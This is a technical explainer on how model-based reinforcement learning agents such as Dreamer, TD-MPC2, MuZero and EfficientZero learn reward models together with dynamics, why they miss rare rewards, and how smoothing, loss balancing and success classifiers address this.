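If the agent sees through a camera, two separate networks would each have to learn to interpret images. Dreamer, a family of agents, avoids this by compressing each image into an internal state that all its predictions share. Small networks called heads then read the reward and other quantities from that state. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, write the training loss of Dreamer 2 as

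$$\mathcal{L} = w_o \mathcal{L}_o + w_r \mathcal{L}_r + w_d \mathcal{L}_d$$

with one term for each thing the model has to get right:

- $\mathcal{L}_o = -\log p(o_t \mid z_t)$ is the error in reconstructing the image $o_t$ from the internal state $z_t$.
- $\mathcal{L}_r = -\log p(r_t \mid z_t)$ is the error in predicting the reward.
- $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the gap between the internal state that the model predicts before it sees the new image and the one it computes afterwards.

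In this design, "jointly" means that all three losses adjust the same encoder and transition network. Errors can therefore spread during training as well as in rollouts. If the encoder leaves out a small object that determines the reward, the reward head cannot recover it. Faulty reward labels can also distort the state that the model uses to predict the future.

*TD-MPC2* (2023) describes a planning agent that also has a shared state but never reconstructs the image. Its loss over a short recorded sequence is

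$$\sum_{t} \lambda^t \Big( \lVert z'_t - \operatorname{sg}(h(s'_t)) \rVert^2 + \text{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + \text{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t) \Big)$$

Here $h$ is the encoder, $z'_t$ the predicted next internal state and $q_t$ an estimate of the return. The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ means that training treats the encoded state as a fixed target, and CE is the cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification. The encoder could bring the first term to zero by giving every state the same code. The reward and value terms penalise this, because a constant code cannot predict rewards that vary.

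Both TD-MPC2 and Dreamer 3 treat reward prediction as classification. The reward head assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward values, and the prediction is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. With a squared error, a reward of 1,000 would produce far larger training gradients than a reward of 1. Classification stops the size of the gradients from depending on the size of the reward, so the same training settings can work for tasks with very different rewards.

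### A model trained only on reward, value and policy

MuZero, a program from 2020 that learned board games and Atari games, goes further and predicts neither the next observation nor an encoding of it. Starting from a real observation, it updates its internal state through $K$ recorded actions. In outline, its loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big( \ell_r(\hat r_k, r_{t+k}) + \ell_v(\hat v_k, v_{t+k}) + \ell_p(\hat p_k, \pi_{t+k}) \Big)$$

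The targets are the recorded reward, an estimate of the return, and the action probabilities that MuZero's own search found.

Learning the reward and dynamics "jointly" now means that the dynamics have no loss of their own. They are trained only to make the model's other predictions accurate, so reward errors and dynamics errors are no longer separate. If the model predicts the wrong reward after three steps, training backpropagates the error through all three transitions.

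A model learned from rewards alone can ignore details that do not affect the task, but rewards provide little information about how the world works. When Ma and colleagues removed the image loss from Dreamer 2, the agent learned less efficiently and its results varied widely between runs. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, also learned slowly on three image-based robot tasks.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested Dreamer 3 on 14 tasks while stopping either the image loss or the reward and value losses from shaping its internal state. Most of the agent's performance depended on the image loss. Dreamer 3 also outperformed MuZero on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation, but the two programs differ in too many ways for this to show which design is better.

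### How the policy uses predicted rewards

A planner such as TD-MPC2 uses the reward model to score candidate action sequences, so it can tolerate reward errors as long as the best sequence still scores highest.

Dreamer uses predicted rewards as training targets for its critic, $V$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the target as

$$V_t^\lambda = \hat r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\,V_{t+1}^\lambda\big)$$

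The critic's target mixes predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates, so errors in the reward model build up. Dreamer 3 uses a discount factor of 0.997 and rollouts of 16 steps. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward model that is 0.01 too high at every step initially raises the target by about 0.1. As the critic learns from these targets, the error grows to $0.01/(1 - 0.997)$, or about 3.3. To limit these errors where rewards are hard to predict, Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on recorded trajectories with their real rewards.

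A constant error in the reward is harmless if all episodes last equally long, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Timor and colleagues prove a general version of this for REINFORCE. Random reward noise with mean zero only adds variance, which more rollouts reduce. A systematic error adds the gradient of the expected total error to the policy gradient, and more rollouts don't remove this bias. The errors of a fitted reward model are systematic, since its prediction for a given state is wrong by the same amount every time.

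Dreamer 3 trains its policy with REINFORCE, so it never needs the slope of the reward model. MEMB does need it. For a recorded state $s$, an action $a$ from the policy and a predicted next state $s'$, MEMB follows

$$\nabla_\theta V(s) \approx \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial a}\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta} + \gamma\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial a}\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

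plus a term that encourages varied actions. The reward model sees a real state here, so errors in the dynamics model affect only the second term.

Lan, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *Model-free Policy Learning with Reward Gradients*, isolated the effect of the reward's slope by adding it to PPO without a dynamics model. In their first tests, on problems with a single decision, the slope made learning much faster when the reward was a narrow peak. When the reward was a hole surrounded by a plateau, the agent escaped the hole faster than ordinary PPO but slowed down as the reward flattened, and ended up behind.

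In a small navigation task, the slope of the true reward helped more than the slope of a learned one, though final performance was similar. This makes sense because the network was trained on reward values, and it can fit those closely without matching the slopes. The learned slope clearly helped on three of six simulated robots, helped slightly on one and hurt on two.

### A slope where the true reward has none

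A learned reward helps gradient-based search mainly because a neural network is continuous, so it replaces a jump in the true reward with a slope. First-order gradients can follow that slope, whereas the true reward would give them no useful signal. The critic in the drone race made the gate bonus usable in a similar way.

For the arm's success-or-failure reward, we measure position from the near edge of the tolerance, the 59 cm mark, so success starts at 0. Suppose the sensor has recorded a reward of 0 at many positions up to −0.5 cm and a reward of 1 from 0.5 cm onwards, with no readings in between. Suppose also that the current policy stops the arm 1 cm short of the edge on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If we ignore the far edge, the true slope of the expected reward is 0.242 per centimetre, as in the earlier step example.

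| Fitted reward | Steepest slope in the gap (per cm) | Average first-order gradient | Slope 10 cm short of the edge (per cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line across the gap | 1 | 0.242 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, within 0.01 of the data | 2.3 | 0.242 | about $10^{-39}$ |
| Decision tree, step in the middle | 0 except at the step | 0 | 0 |

All three fits agree with the recorded scores to within 0.01. They differ only in the assumption built into each about the gap, and the slope comes entirely from that assumption. The line and the sigmoid give almost exactly the right gradient because both happen to place the middle of the ramp at the true edge.

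If success really started at 0.4 cm, the recorded scores and the fits would be the same. The true slope would be 0.150, but the search would still follow 0.242. If success started at −0.4 cm, the true slope would be 0.333. In both cases the gradient points the right way, which is often enough to make progress, but the model's best stopping position may be slightly wrong.

More data near the edge makes the reward model more accurate but its gradient noisier. With a gap of 1 cm, the first-order gradient through the straight line has a standard deviation of 0.43 per sample, compared with 0.58 for the zeroth-order gradient. If new data shrinks the gap to 0.02 cm, the line has a slope of 50 and only one sample in 200 lands on it, which raises the standard deviation to 3.5. The better fit then has the same problem as the steep sigmoid.

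Learning the reward does not help far from the goal, because the sensor has recorded only zeros there. A neural network's fit is never exactly flat, but its small errors can be worse than no slope. If the prediction drifts by 0.01 over 5 cm, a gradient-based search will follow that slope of 0.002 per centimetre in whichever direction it points.

### Balancing thousands of pixels against one reward

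When the image and reward losses train a shared internal state, their relative weights also matter. Dreamer's image loss adds up the errors in all 12,288 numbers of a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, while its reward loss covers one number. Dreamer 2 gave the two losses equal weights by default, and Ma and colleagues found that its reward loss was about 100 times smaller than its image loss, so the image loss dominated training.

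Raising the reward weight $w_r$ from the default of 1 to 10 and 100 made agents learn much faster on three simulated robot tasks. To see why, researchers trained agents on one fixed set of recordings of a robot pulling up a lever. With the default weight, the model associated the lever's movement with the robot's and predicted the wrong rewards for an attempt in which the lever never lifted. With a weight of 100, it correctly predicted whether the lever moved.

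The right weight varies between tasks and during training, so HarmonyDream learns it. Each loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ gets an adjustable scale $\sigma_i$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\sigma_i} + \log \sigma_i\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_i$ to zero gives $\sigma_i = \mathcal{L}_i$, so every loss contributes about 1. A very small loss would then get a large weight, which can make training unstable. Ma and colleagues therefore replace $\log \sigma_i$ with $\log(1+\sigma_i)$. For a loss of 0.01, this lowers the weight from 100 to 9.5.

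The balanced version of Dreamer 2 succeeded in over 75% of attempts at a pushing task and over 90% at an assembly task, while the default version learned neither. In two other robot tasks, success rose by 28 and 50 percentage points. Balancing also improved Dreamer 3, which reached 136.5% of average human performance on a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per Atari game.

Balancing helped most when the image contained small but important objects or a distracting background, and made little difference on tasks with clean images and large objects. This pattern helps reconcile these results with the Dreamer 3 test, in which the image loss mattered most. A model needs the image loss to learn how the scene behaves, and enough weight on the reward to retain the details that determine success.

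Later systems have some loss balancing built in. Dreamer 4, for example, divides each loss by a running estimate of its typical size, which has much the same effect as HarmonyDream's learned scales.

### Uncertainty about the reward and the next state together

For the arm, uncertainty about the dynamics and uncertainty about the reward are closely related. If the next push carries the arm further towards the target than expected, the reward will probably also be higher than expected. Most methods that estimate both uncertainties treat them as independent, but Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, use this relationship to decide what to explore.

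Their method, HOT-GP, fits a single Gaussian process to the next state and the reward, including the covariance between them. A neural network provides the average prediction. For each simulated step, the program does two things:

1. It draws a reward from the upper part of the predicted distribution. The cut-off starts at the 10th percentile and rises during training to the 30th, 50th or 70th, because early reward predictions are unreliable.
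2. It calculates the next state that it would expect if that reward were correct:

$$\mathbb{E}[s' \mid r] = \mu_s + \frac{\Sigma_{sr}}{\Sigma_{rr}}\,(r - \mu_r)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_r$ are the predicted averages of the next state and the reward, $\Sigma_{rr}$ is the variance of the reward, and $\Sigma_{sr}$ is its covariance with the next state. Suppose the model predicts that the arm will move to 50 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and earn a reward of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the correlation is 0.8 and the program draws a reward of 0.5, the expected position becomes 53.2 cm. With a correlation of 0, it would stay at 50 cm, and the policy would train on a high reward paired with a state that is unlikely to produce it.

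HOT-GP matched SAC's final performance on a simulated running robot after 250,000 steps, while SAC needed 3 million. On a reaching task with a sparse reward, it learned much faster than MBPO, an established method that uses an ensemble of neural networks, and faster than a version of MBPO that drew optimistic rewards without linking them to the next state. A greedy search did just as well in a simple maze, but the most optimistic setting did best in a harder maze with several dead ends.

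This comparison does not isolate the effect of the covariance, because MBPO uses a different kind of model. Bayrooti and colleagues tested the effect more directly by removing the covariance from HOT-GP itself, which lowered performance on a robot coverage task. Performance also fell when they extended the simulated rollouts from one step to five, probably because optimism amplifies errors in the model. When a penalty for large actions made up as much as half of the reward, HOT-GP spent much of its exploration on the penalty instead of the target.

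### World models since 2025

Recent world models learn much of their dynamics from video, which usually comes without rewards, so they tend to learn the reward late in training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) trains Dreamer 4 in three phases. The model first learns to predict video. It then learns to predict rewards and actions from labelled recordings while it continues to train on video. Finally, the policy trains on the model's rollouts, using rewards predicted by the reward head.

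During the second phase, the reward loss still adjusts the shared network, so errors can spread as in earlier versions of Dreamer. As a safeguard, the parts of the network that receive the task description can read the predicted scene but cannot change it, so the task can influence the predicted future only through the agent's actions. In the third phase, the shared network stays frozen and only the policy and critic change. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only recorded data. But with no new data, nothing corrects the reward head if the improved policy exploits its errors.

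Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks. Although every recording came with reward labels, they added the reward head only after the model had learned to predict video, and then let the reward loss adjust the dynamics model. They found that when given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder sometimes replaced its walls with those of a maze from the training data. The model then predicted the future of the wrong maze, and a reward head that uses those predictions cannot detect the error.

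Other recent work learns the reward separately from the dynamics. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a small classifier predicts from a frozen world model's internal state whether a robot has completed its task. The predicted success serves as the reward. A rollout stops once the classifier is more than 90% confident, so the policy cannot keep collecting reward after it has finished. The researchers trained no reward model for a second world model because they judged its dynamics too inaccurate for policy optimisation.

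In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use no reward model. They train a language model to do household tasks in a text environment, where the only reward is 1 for success at the end. Because this reward is not discounted, the critic's value for a state estimates the probability of success. Their method, WM-PPO, predicts what the agent would observe after each of several candidate actions and uses the critic to value each predicted result. Comparing these values gives the policy feedback long before the final reward.

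WM-PPO raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% on household tasks and from 39.3% to 52.9% on harder science tasks, with about as much real interaction as PPO. Gao and colleagues tested the predictions separately by having a fixed policy propose four actions at each step. Choosing among them by majority vote gave 56.9% success. Choosing the action whose predicted next observation had the highest critic value gave 66.4%, close to the 70.4% achieved with the real next observation.

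The critic's comparisons were often unreliable. Among 195 pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, it ranked only 57% correctly, although it was right on 11 of the 12 clearest pairs. WM-PPO therefore gives more weight to comparisons with large differences in value if similar comparisons have matched real outcomes. WM-PPO also needs a critic trained on enough successes, and the policy in these tests already completed more than half of its tasks.

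## Why do learned reward models miss rare rewards?

A reward model can miss rewards that are in its own training data. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, compared the rewards that agents received with the rewards that Dreamer 3's reward head predicted for the same episodes. The head left out many of the rare ones in all four of their tasks:

- **RoboDesk.** A robot arm has to push a block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order. Each completed step earns 300, on top of small rewards for getting closer.
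- **Hand.** A robot hand turns a block to a series of orientations and earns 300 for each, again on top of small rewards.
- **Earthmoving.** A wheel loader earns large rewards for picking up rocks and for dumping them in a truck.
- **Crafter.** In this survival game, the agent earns 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as mining a diamond.

The policies failed at the steps whose rewards the reward head missed. In RoboDesk, the head did not reliably detect the end of the second step, and the agent got stuck after the first. In Earthmoving, the head missed the rewards for dumping, and the agent often dropped its rocks outside the truck. In the version of Dreamer 3 that Lee and colleagues tested, the critic learned only from predicted rewards, so it could not learn the value of rewards the head missed.

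### A late prediction costs more than none

Lee and colleagues suspected that the cause was timing. Suppose a block lands in the bin at step 4 and earns a reward of 1, but the model predicts that reward at step 5. The total squared error is 2, with 1 from the missed reward at step 4 and 1 from the false prediction at step 5. If the model predicted no reward at all, the total would be only 1.

The order changes if the program spreads the reward evenly over steps 3, 4 and 5 before training, so that each step earns a third:

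| Prediction | Error on the original reward | Error on the spread reward |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 0 |
| One step late | 2 | 0.22 |
| Two steps late | 2 | 0.44 |
| No reward | 1 | 0.33 |

A wider spread tolerates larger timing errors. With nine steps, a prediction that is four steps late still costs less than predicting nothing.

DreamSmooth applies this idea to every episode before storing it. It replaces each reward $r_t$ with a weighted average of its neighbours:

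$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1$$

Because the weights $f_i$ add up to 1, smoothing moves reward between time steps without changing the total, except near the ends of an episode, where the program fills the window by repeating the first or last reward. With a nine-step average, a reward on the final step therefore counts 1.67 times, which matters for tasks that end on success.

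Lee and colleagues tried three sets of weights for smoothing rewards: a bell curve with a standard deviation of three steps, an even spread over nine steps, and a moving average that only delays rewards. The bell curve and the even spread clearly improved Dreamer 3's final performance and learning speed on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, though the size of the gains is uncertain because each result comes from three random seeds. Smoothing also helped two other model-based methods, TD-MPC and MBPO, on Hand. It made little difference on 13 standard control and Atari tasks, where rewards are easier to predict.

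Crafter was the exception. Smoothing helped the reward model detect rewards more accurately for 15 of the 19 achievements the agents reached, but smoothing with either the bell curve or the even spread produced worse policies than no smoothing.

### Why the direction of smoothing matters

Smoothing is safe if it only delays rewards. Suppose the agent receives a third of each reward at once and a third on each of the next two steps. The reward at each step then depends only on what has already happened. Every trajectory has the same total reward as before, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

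Lee and colleagues prove this by writing the change as a potential difference, a form of reward shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In effect, the potential is the negative of the reward the agent has earned but not yet received. The proof requires the state to include the recent history, and each delayed portion of the reward must be slightly larger to offset discounting. The episode must also last long enough for the agent to receive all of its reward. If it ended at the moment of success, the agent in this example would lose two thirds of its reward.

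Smoothing that uses future rewards has no such guarantee, because the reward for a state then depends on what the policy does next. Suppose the program spreads rewards evenly over nine steps, and in every recorded success the arm held a block above the bin and let go within four steps. The recorded reward for holding the block there is then 0.11 per step. Inside the model, a new policy could hold the block there forever, collecting 0.11 at every step, and after nine steps it would have earned as much as a real success. Running this policy on the real robot would correct the model, because those steps would earn 0, but the policy would already have learned the wrong behaviour.

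Lee and colleagues also prove that smoothing in either direction leaves the total reward of a finished trajectory unchanged. The guarantee still does not hold, because a reward model has to predict the reward before the trajectory is finished. They acknowledge this and rely on the reward model adapting as the policy changes, which seems to have worked on three of their tasks.

A further test on Crafter supports this account. It compared even spreads that used only past rewards, only future rewards, or both. The past-only version produced the best policies and the future-only version the worst. The two versions that used future rewards also led to more predictions of rewards that never came. Higher detection rates can therefore accompany worse policies if false alarms also increase.

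### Predicting a running total

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) had already described the timing problem in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, using Pong as an example. If a paddle stays still, a person can tell that it will miss the ball, but not the exact frame on which the player will lose the point. Their agent EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, therefore predicts the sum of the rewards up to each step instead of each reward separately.

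If a reward of 1 arrives at the second of five steps, the running total is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. A prediction that is one step late gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which has a squared error of 1, while predicting zero at every step has an error of 4. Training on the running total therefore gives a late prediction a smaller error than a missing one, without changing the rewards themselves. EfficientZero can use this method because its planner only needs the sum of the rewards.

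On a fixed set of Pong recordings, a network that predicted individual rewards fitted its training data better than one that predicted their running total, but its predictions five steps ahead were much worse on new data. Removing the running-total prediction from EfficientZero lowered its mean score on 26 Atari games from 194% of human performance to 148%, and its median from 109% to 55%. Ye and colleagues found that predicting the total helped mainly early in training.

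### Does the explanation fit Dreamer 3's loss?

The timing argument assumes squared error, but Dreamer 3 trains its reward head with cross-entropy over a set of reward bins. The argument also compares only two options, the full reward at one step or no reward at all. A model can hedge instead. Suppose a reward of 1 is equally likely to arrive at any of five steps, and the model cannot tell which. The expected losses are:

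| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward at the middle step | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| No reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| One fifth of the reward at each step | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

For cross-entropy, the top two rows assume the model is 99% confident at each step, and the last row assumes it assigns the reward a 20% probability at each step.

Predicting nothing beats a confident guess under all three losses, so that part of the argument also holds for Dreamer 3. But under squared error and cross-entropy, hedging by spreading the prediction over the possible times is better still, and the predictions then add up to 1, the correct total. Uncertainty about timing should therefore blur Dreamer 3's predictions rather than make them vanish. Only absolute error favours predicting nothing over hedging. This matches a test on RoboDesk, where Lee and colleagues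 found that absolute error made the agent much worse and that smoothing helped with all three losses.

In some of the reported misses, the model may have predicted the reward but spread it over several steps. On Crafter, Lee and colleagues counted a reward as detected if the prediction exceeded half of the target at the exact step. The original reward is 1, so a prediction of 0.2 at each of five steps counts as a miss. Smoothing with the bell curve lowers the target's peak to about 0.13, so a prediction of 0.07 is enough. The improvement on 15 of 19 achievements therefore partly reflects an easier test.

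Scaling can also shrink the predictions of large rewards. Lee and colleagues compress reward targets with $\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which turns RoboDesk's reward of 300 into 5.7. If the reward is equally likely to come at any of five steps, the best prediction under squared error is a fifth of 5.7, or 1.14, at each step. Converting 1.14 back to the original scale gives only 2.1, so the five predictions add up to about 11 instead of 300. A bin-based head has the same bias if it averages on the compressed scale. The formulas Hafner and colleagues give for Dreamer 3 avoid this bias by averaging on the original scale. The effect is much milder for Crafter's rewards of 1, where the five predictions add up to about three quarters of the reward.

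### Too few examples, hidden events and chance

Learned reward models miss rare rewards partly because their training data is imbalanced. A RoboDesk episode has 300 decisions and at most three large rewards, so at least 99% of decisions bring none. An agent that has mastered only the first stage of the task gets just one large reward per episode. Dreamer 3's reward head also starts by predicting zero everywhere. Hafner and colleagues chose this because large random predictions at the start delayed learning, but it means the head must learn every reward from the examples it gets.

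Lee and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance by drawing half of the training sequences from those that contained a large reward. The agent learned RoboDesk better than before but more slowly than with smoothing, so imbalance is part of the problem. It probably matters more than this test suggests, because most steps in the selected sequences still have no large reward. Smoothing over nine steps helps with imbalance as well as timing, since it turns three rewarded steps into as many as 27.

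Lee and colleagues enlarged the reward head from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 and saw almost no change. The weight of the reward loss may matter more, because the image loss can dominate training. Ma and colleagues note that DreamerPro, a variant of Dreamer, uses a reward weight of 1,000 by default.

A reward model can miss a reward when its input doesn't show the event that triggers it. In RoboDesk, the reward arrives when the block first touches the bin, and the camera often cannot show the exact moment of contact. More recordings from the same camera would not solve this, but another camera or a touch sensor might. The model can also need memory. Crafter rewards each achievement only once, so predicting the reward depends on whether the agent has reached that achievement before. On Hand, TD-MPC could not reliably reach even the first goal when it received state readings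 instead of images, which suggests that poor visibility is not the only cause there.

Some rare rewards depend on chance. When several rocks collide as they fall, for example, small differences decide which of them land in the truck. If a reward arrives one time in five and nothing in the current state reveals when, a fifth of the reward is the correct prediction for a policy that maximises expected return, and no extra sensor or data would improve it. An event that is hidden from the model rather than random is more harmful, because the policy may be able to influence it. If the model predicts the same average reward for a rock over the truck's rim and a rock safely inside it, the policy has no reason to move the rock further in.

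### Events that the dynamics model leaves out

An accurate reward model can also miss a reward if the dynamics model never predicts the event that earns it. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, tested this on 26 Atari games. They started a world model from a real situation, gave it the actions an agent had taken from there, and compared its 60 predicted steps with what had happened. A separate detector, trained on real frames, read the rewards from the predicted images.

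They then replaced a few predicted transitions with the real ones. Replacing those around rewards and episode endings removed a median of 70% of the error in the return, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen transitions removed 17%. The images at these events looked no worse than the others, so ordinary measures of image quality would not have revealed the problem.

Liu and Tang also checked whether the missing events were just mistimed. In the game Freeway, a model trained with squared error on the pixels reproduced 9.1% of reward events at the right step. Accepting events up to eight steps early or late raised this to only 15.3%. Across five games, at least 76% of the shortfall remained with this tolerance, so most of the missing events were absent altogether.

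A diffusion model trained on the same data reproduced 94.3% of Freeway's reward events and cut the error in the return from 0.60 to 0.15. Liu and Tang also trained the same network to make a single prediction with squared error, which averages over possible futures instead of sampling one, and it still reproduced 95% of the events. The choice of network therefore mattered more here than the loss. These results concern predicted images, so they do not rule out timing problems in a reward head like Dreamer 3's.

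### Better targets for the reward model

Even a perfect model of a sparse reward can't help a planner rank plans if none of them reaches success within the planning horizon. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the reward model to predict the success reward plus a potential difference, using the agent's own value estimate as the potential.

SLOPE weights underestimates of the value by 0.55 and overestimates by 0.45, so that rare successes affect the estimate more than they would in a plain average. For a state that leads to success one time in ten, this raises the estimate from 0.10 to about 0.12. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would raise it to 0.5, but too much optimism lowered performance in the experiments.

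After about an hour of training on a real robot arm, SLOPE succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts at pushing a cube and 65% at grasping one. MoDem, a related method that predicts the original reward, succeeded in 15% of attempts at pushing and 35% at grasping. Both methods start from demonstrations, so neither had to find its first success unaided.

#### Success classifiers

Many systems that train robots in video world models now use a classifier to judge from the images whether the task is complete. This makes exact timing less important, because a finished task usually stays visibly finished for a while.

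*WMPO* (2025) describes a typical learned reward model. The last clip of a successful recording is a positive example, while earlier clips from that recording and all clips from failed ones are negative. Each training batch contains equal numbers of both, which corrects the imbalance but inflates the predicted probabilities of success. If one clip in 100 is positive but half of each training batch is, a clip with a true success probability of 5% gets a score of about 84%. The researchers therefore choose the threshold for success on separate validation data.

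The right threshold varies widely. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model gave too many false positives when asked for a yes or no, and reduced them by requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for "yes". *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) lowered its threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 because its classifier, trained on only ten demonstrations, accepted almost no rollouts at 0.9.

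#### A progress score instead of a verdict

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a success classifier with a model that scores partial progress, using rollouts from the same video world model. The classifier is a small image network that gives a reward of 1 when its predicted probability of success is at least 0.5.

The progress model, a vision-language model, takes four consecutive frames and a description of the task and outputs a level from 0 to 10. Its training labels come automatically from the recordings. Every frame of a failed attempt gets 0, success gets 10, and the frames before a success get 1 to 9 depending on how close they are to it in time. Jiang and colleagues rebalance the data so that no level dominates.

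The policy learned faster at first with the progress model, but both versions ended at about the same success rate. The progress model also made rollouts about three times slower, so Jiang and colleagues used the classifier for their main experiments. With the classifier, WoVR raised average success on four sets of simulated tasks from 40.5% to 69.5%. Much of that gain comes from other parts of the system, since WMPO reached only 50.9% with a similar kind of classifier. Success was also not rare under the starting policy. A progress score might make more difference if the policy almost never succeeded, although its labels would then be almost all zeros.

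#### From missed rewards to false ones

Recent classifiers miss few successes but accept some failures. In *GroundedDream* (2026), a classifier trained on 2,000 simulated recordings judged 468 of 500 new ones correctly. It recognised 268 of the 276 successes and wrongly accepted 24 of the 224 failures.

More than half of those recordings were successes. If a policy succeeded only 5% of the time and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about two thirds of the rollouts the classifier accepted would be failures.

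## What reward should a state get if it exists only in the model?

A faulty dynamics model can predict impossible states, such as a position of 104 cm on the arm's 100 cm rail. Neither a reward formula nor a learned reward model is reliable in such states.

Erik Talvitie analysed this problem in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, using a small video game called Shooter.

### A broken explosion

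In Shooter, a spaceship moves left and right at the bottom of the screen and fires bullets at three targets near the top. Each shot costs 1 point. A hit in the middle of a target earns 20 points and any other hit earns 10. The shape of the explosion shows how many points the hit was worth.

The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a block of 7 by 5 pixels around it. When a bullet is just below a target, it lies outside this block for some of the target's pixels. The model can't use the bullet to predict those pixels, so it draws an explosion with some of the pixels wrong. More data would not help, because a model of this form can't represent the correct prediction.

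An engineer who knows the rules would probably write a reward function that checks for a complete explosion at each target position. This function is correct on every real screen, but it returns 0 on the broken screen because the explosion there is incomplete, so a planner that uses it gets no reward for hitting a bullseye. A learned reward model is trained on real screens, which contain no broken explosions, so its prediction depends on how it happens to generalise.

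Talvitie suggests a reward of 20 for the broken screen, because the same actions would have hit a bullseye in the real game. This answer applies only to this model. If another faulty model drew the same screen after a miss, the right reward would be 0.

### Two bounds on the same error

The analysis uses a simple planner. For each available action, the planner takes that action in the model, continues with random actions for a fixed number of steps, and averages the return over many rollouts. It then executes the action with the highest average. The chosen action can be poor if the model assigns these rollouts the wrong values. Talvitie bounds the loss in return by $4/(1-\gamma)$ times the average value error, plus a term for the planner's limitations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 40.

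To see where the value error comes from, start the model and the real environment in the same state and run the same actions in both. Call the real states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and the model's states $z_1, z_2, \dots$, with $z_1 = s_1$. Let $M$ be the largest possible reward and $T$ the length of the rollout. The usual kind of bound adds an error for the reward model to an error for the dynamics model:

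$$\text{value error} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big|r(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big| \;+\; 2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(z_{t+1}\neq s_{t+1})$$

The first term tests the reward model only on real states. The second adds a penalty of up to $2M$ for each wrong state, whatever reward the model predicts there.

The tighter bound compares the two sequences of rewards directly:

$$\text{value error} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big|r(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(z_t,a_t)\big|$$

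Talvitie calls the right-hand side the *hallucinated reward error*. It has no separate term for the dynamics, so a wrong state adds nothing to the error if its predicted reward matches the real one.

The difference between the bounds can be large. Suppose the real arm stays pressed against its end stop at 100 cm for a 20-step rollout, while the dynamics model puts it at 104 cm from the second step on. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so $M = 1$, and the reward model is correct at every real position. If the reward model returns 0 at 104 cm, as it does at 100 cm, the tighter bound is 0 and the model's value for the rollout is correct. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the usual bound allows an error of 15.6, although the highest possible return for a rollout of this length is 8.8.

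In the proof of the tighter bound, both rollouts use the same actions, so the difference between their returns is the discounted sum of their reward differences. The bound follows because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values.

This bound is at least as tight as the usual one, which we can show by splitting the steps into two groups. Where the model's state is correct, the difference in reward is the reward model's ordinary error on a real state, which the first term of the usual bound covers. Where the state is wrong, the difference is at most $M$, and the second term of the usual bound allows $2M$.

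Both steps depend on assumptions, one of which is that the actions in a rollout do not depend on the current state. This is true of random actions. The arm's policy violates this assumption because it pushes harder when the arm is further from the target. Once the real and predicted positions differed, the policy would choose different actions on the rail and in the model.

The environment must also be deterministic. Otherwise even a perfect model can have a large paired error. If a reward of 0 or 1 depends on a coin toss, the real toss and the simulated one differ half the time, so the average error is 0.5 even though the model's expected reward is right. Talvitie argues that this assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because many environments that seem random, such as Atari games, are deterministic but too complex to predict.

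The guarantee therefore doesn't cover policy search on the arm, whose motor is noisy and whose policy reacts to its position. An engineer could still record the actions taken on the real arm and replay them in the model, as Liu and Tang did with Atari games, but the proof wouldn't apply.

### Training on pairs

The tighter bound leads directly to a way of training the reward model. Talvitie added it to an existing algorithm, Hallucinated DAgger-MC, which repeats four steps:

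1. **Choose starting points.** Half come from running the current plan. Most of the others come from an exploration distribution, which should include the states that a good policy would visit.
2. **Run both.** From each starting point, the program runs the same random actions in the real environment and in the dynamics model.
3. **Store pairs.** For the reward model, it stores each model state $z_t$ with the reward that the *real* environment gave at that step. For the dynamics model, it stores $z_t$ with the next real state $s_{t+1}$.
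4. **Refit and replan.** It updates both models, giving later steps less weight in the reward model's training, and makes a new plan.

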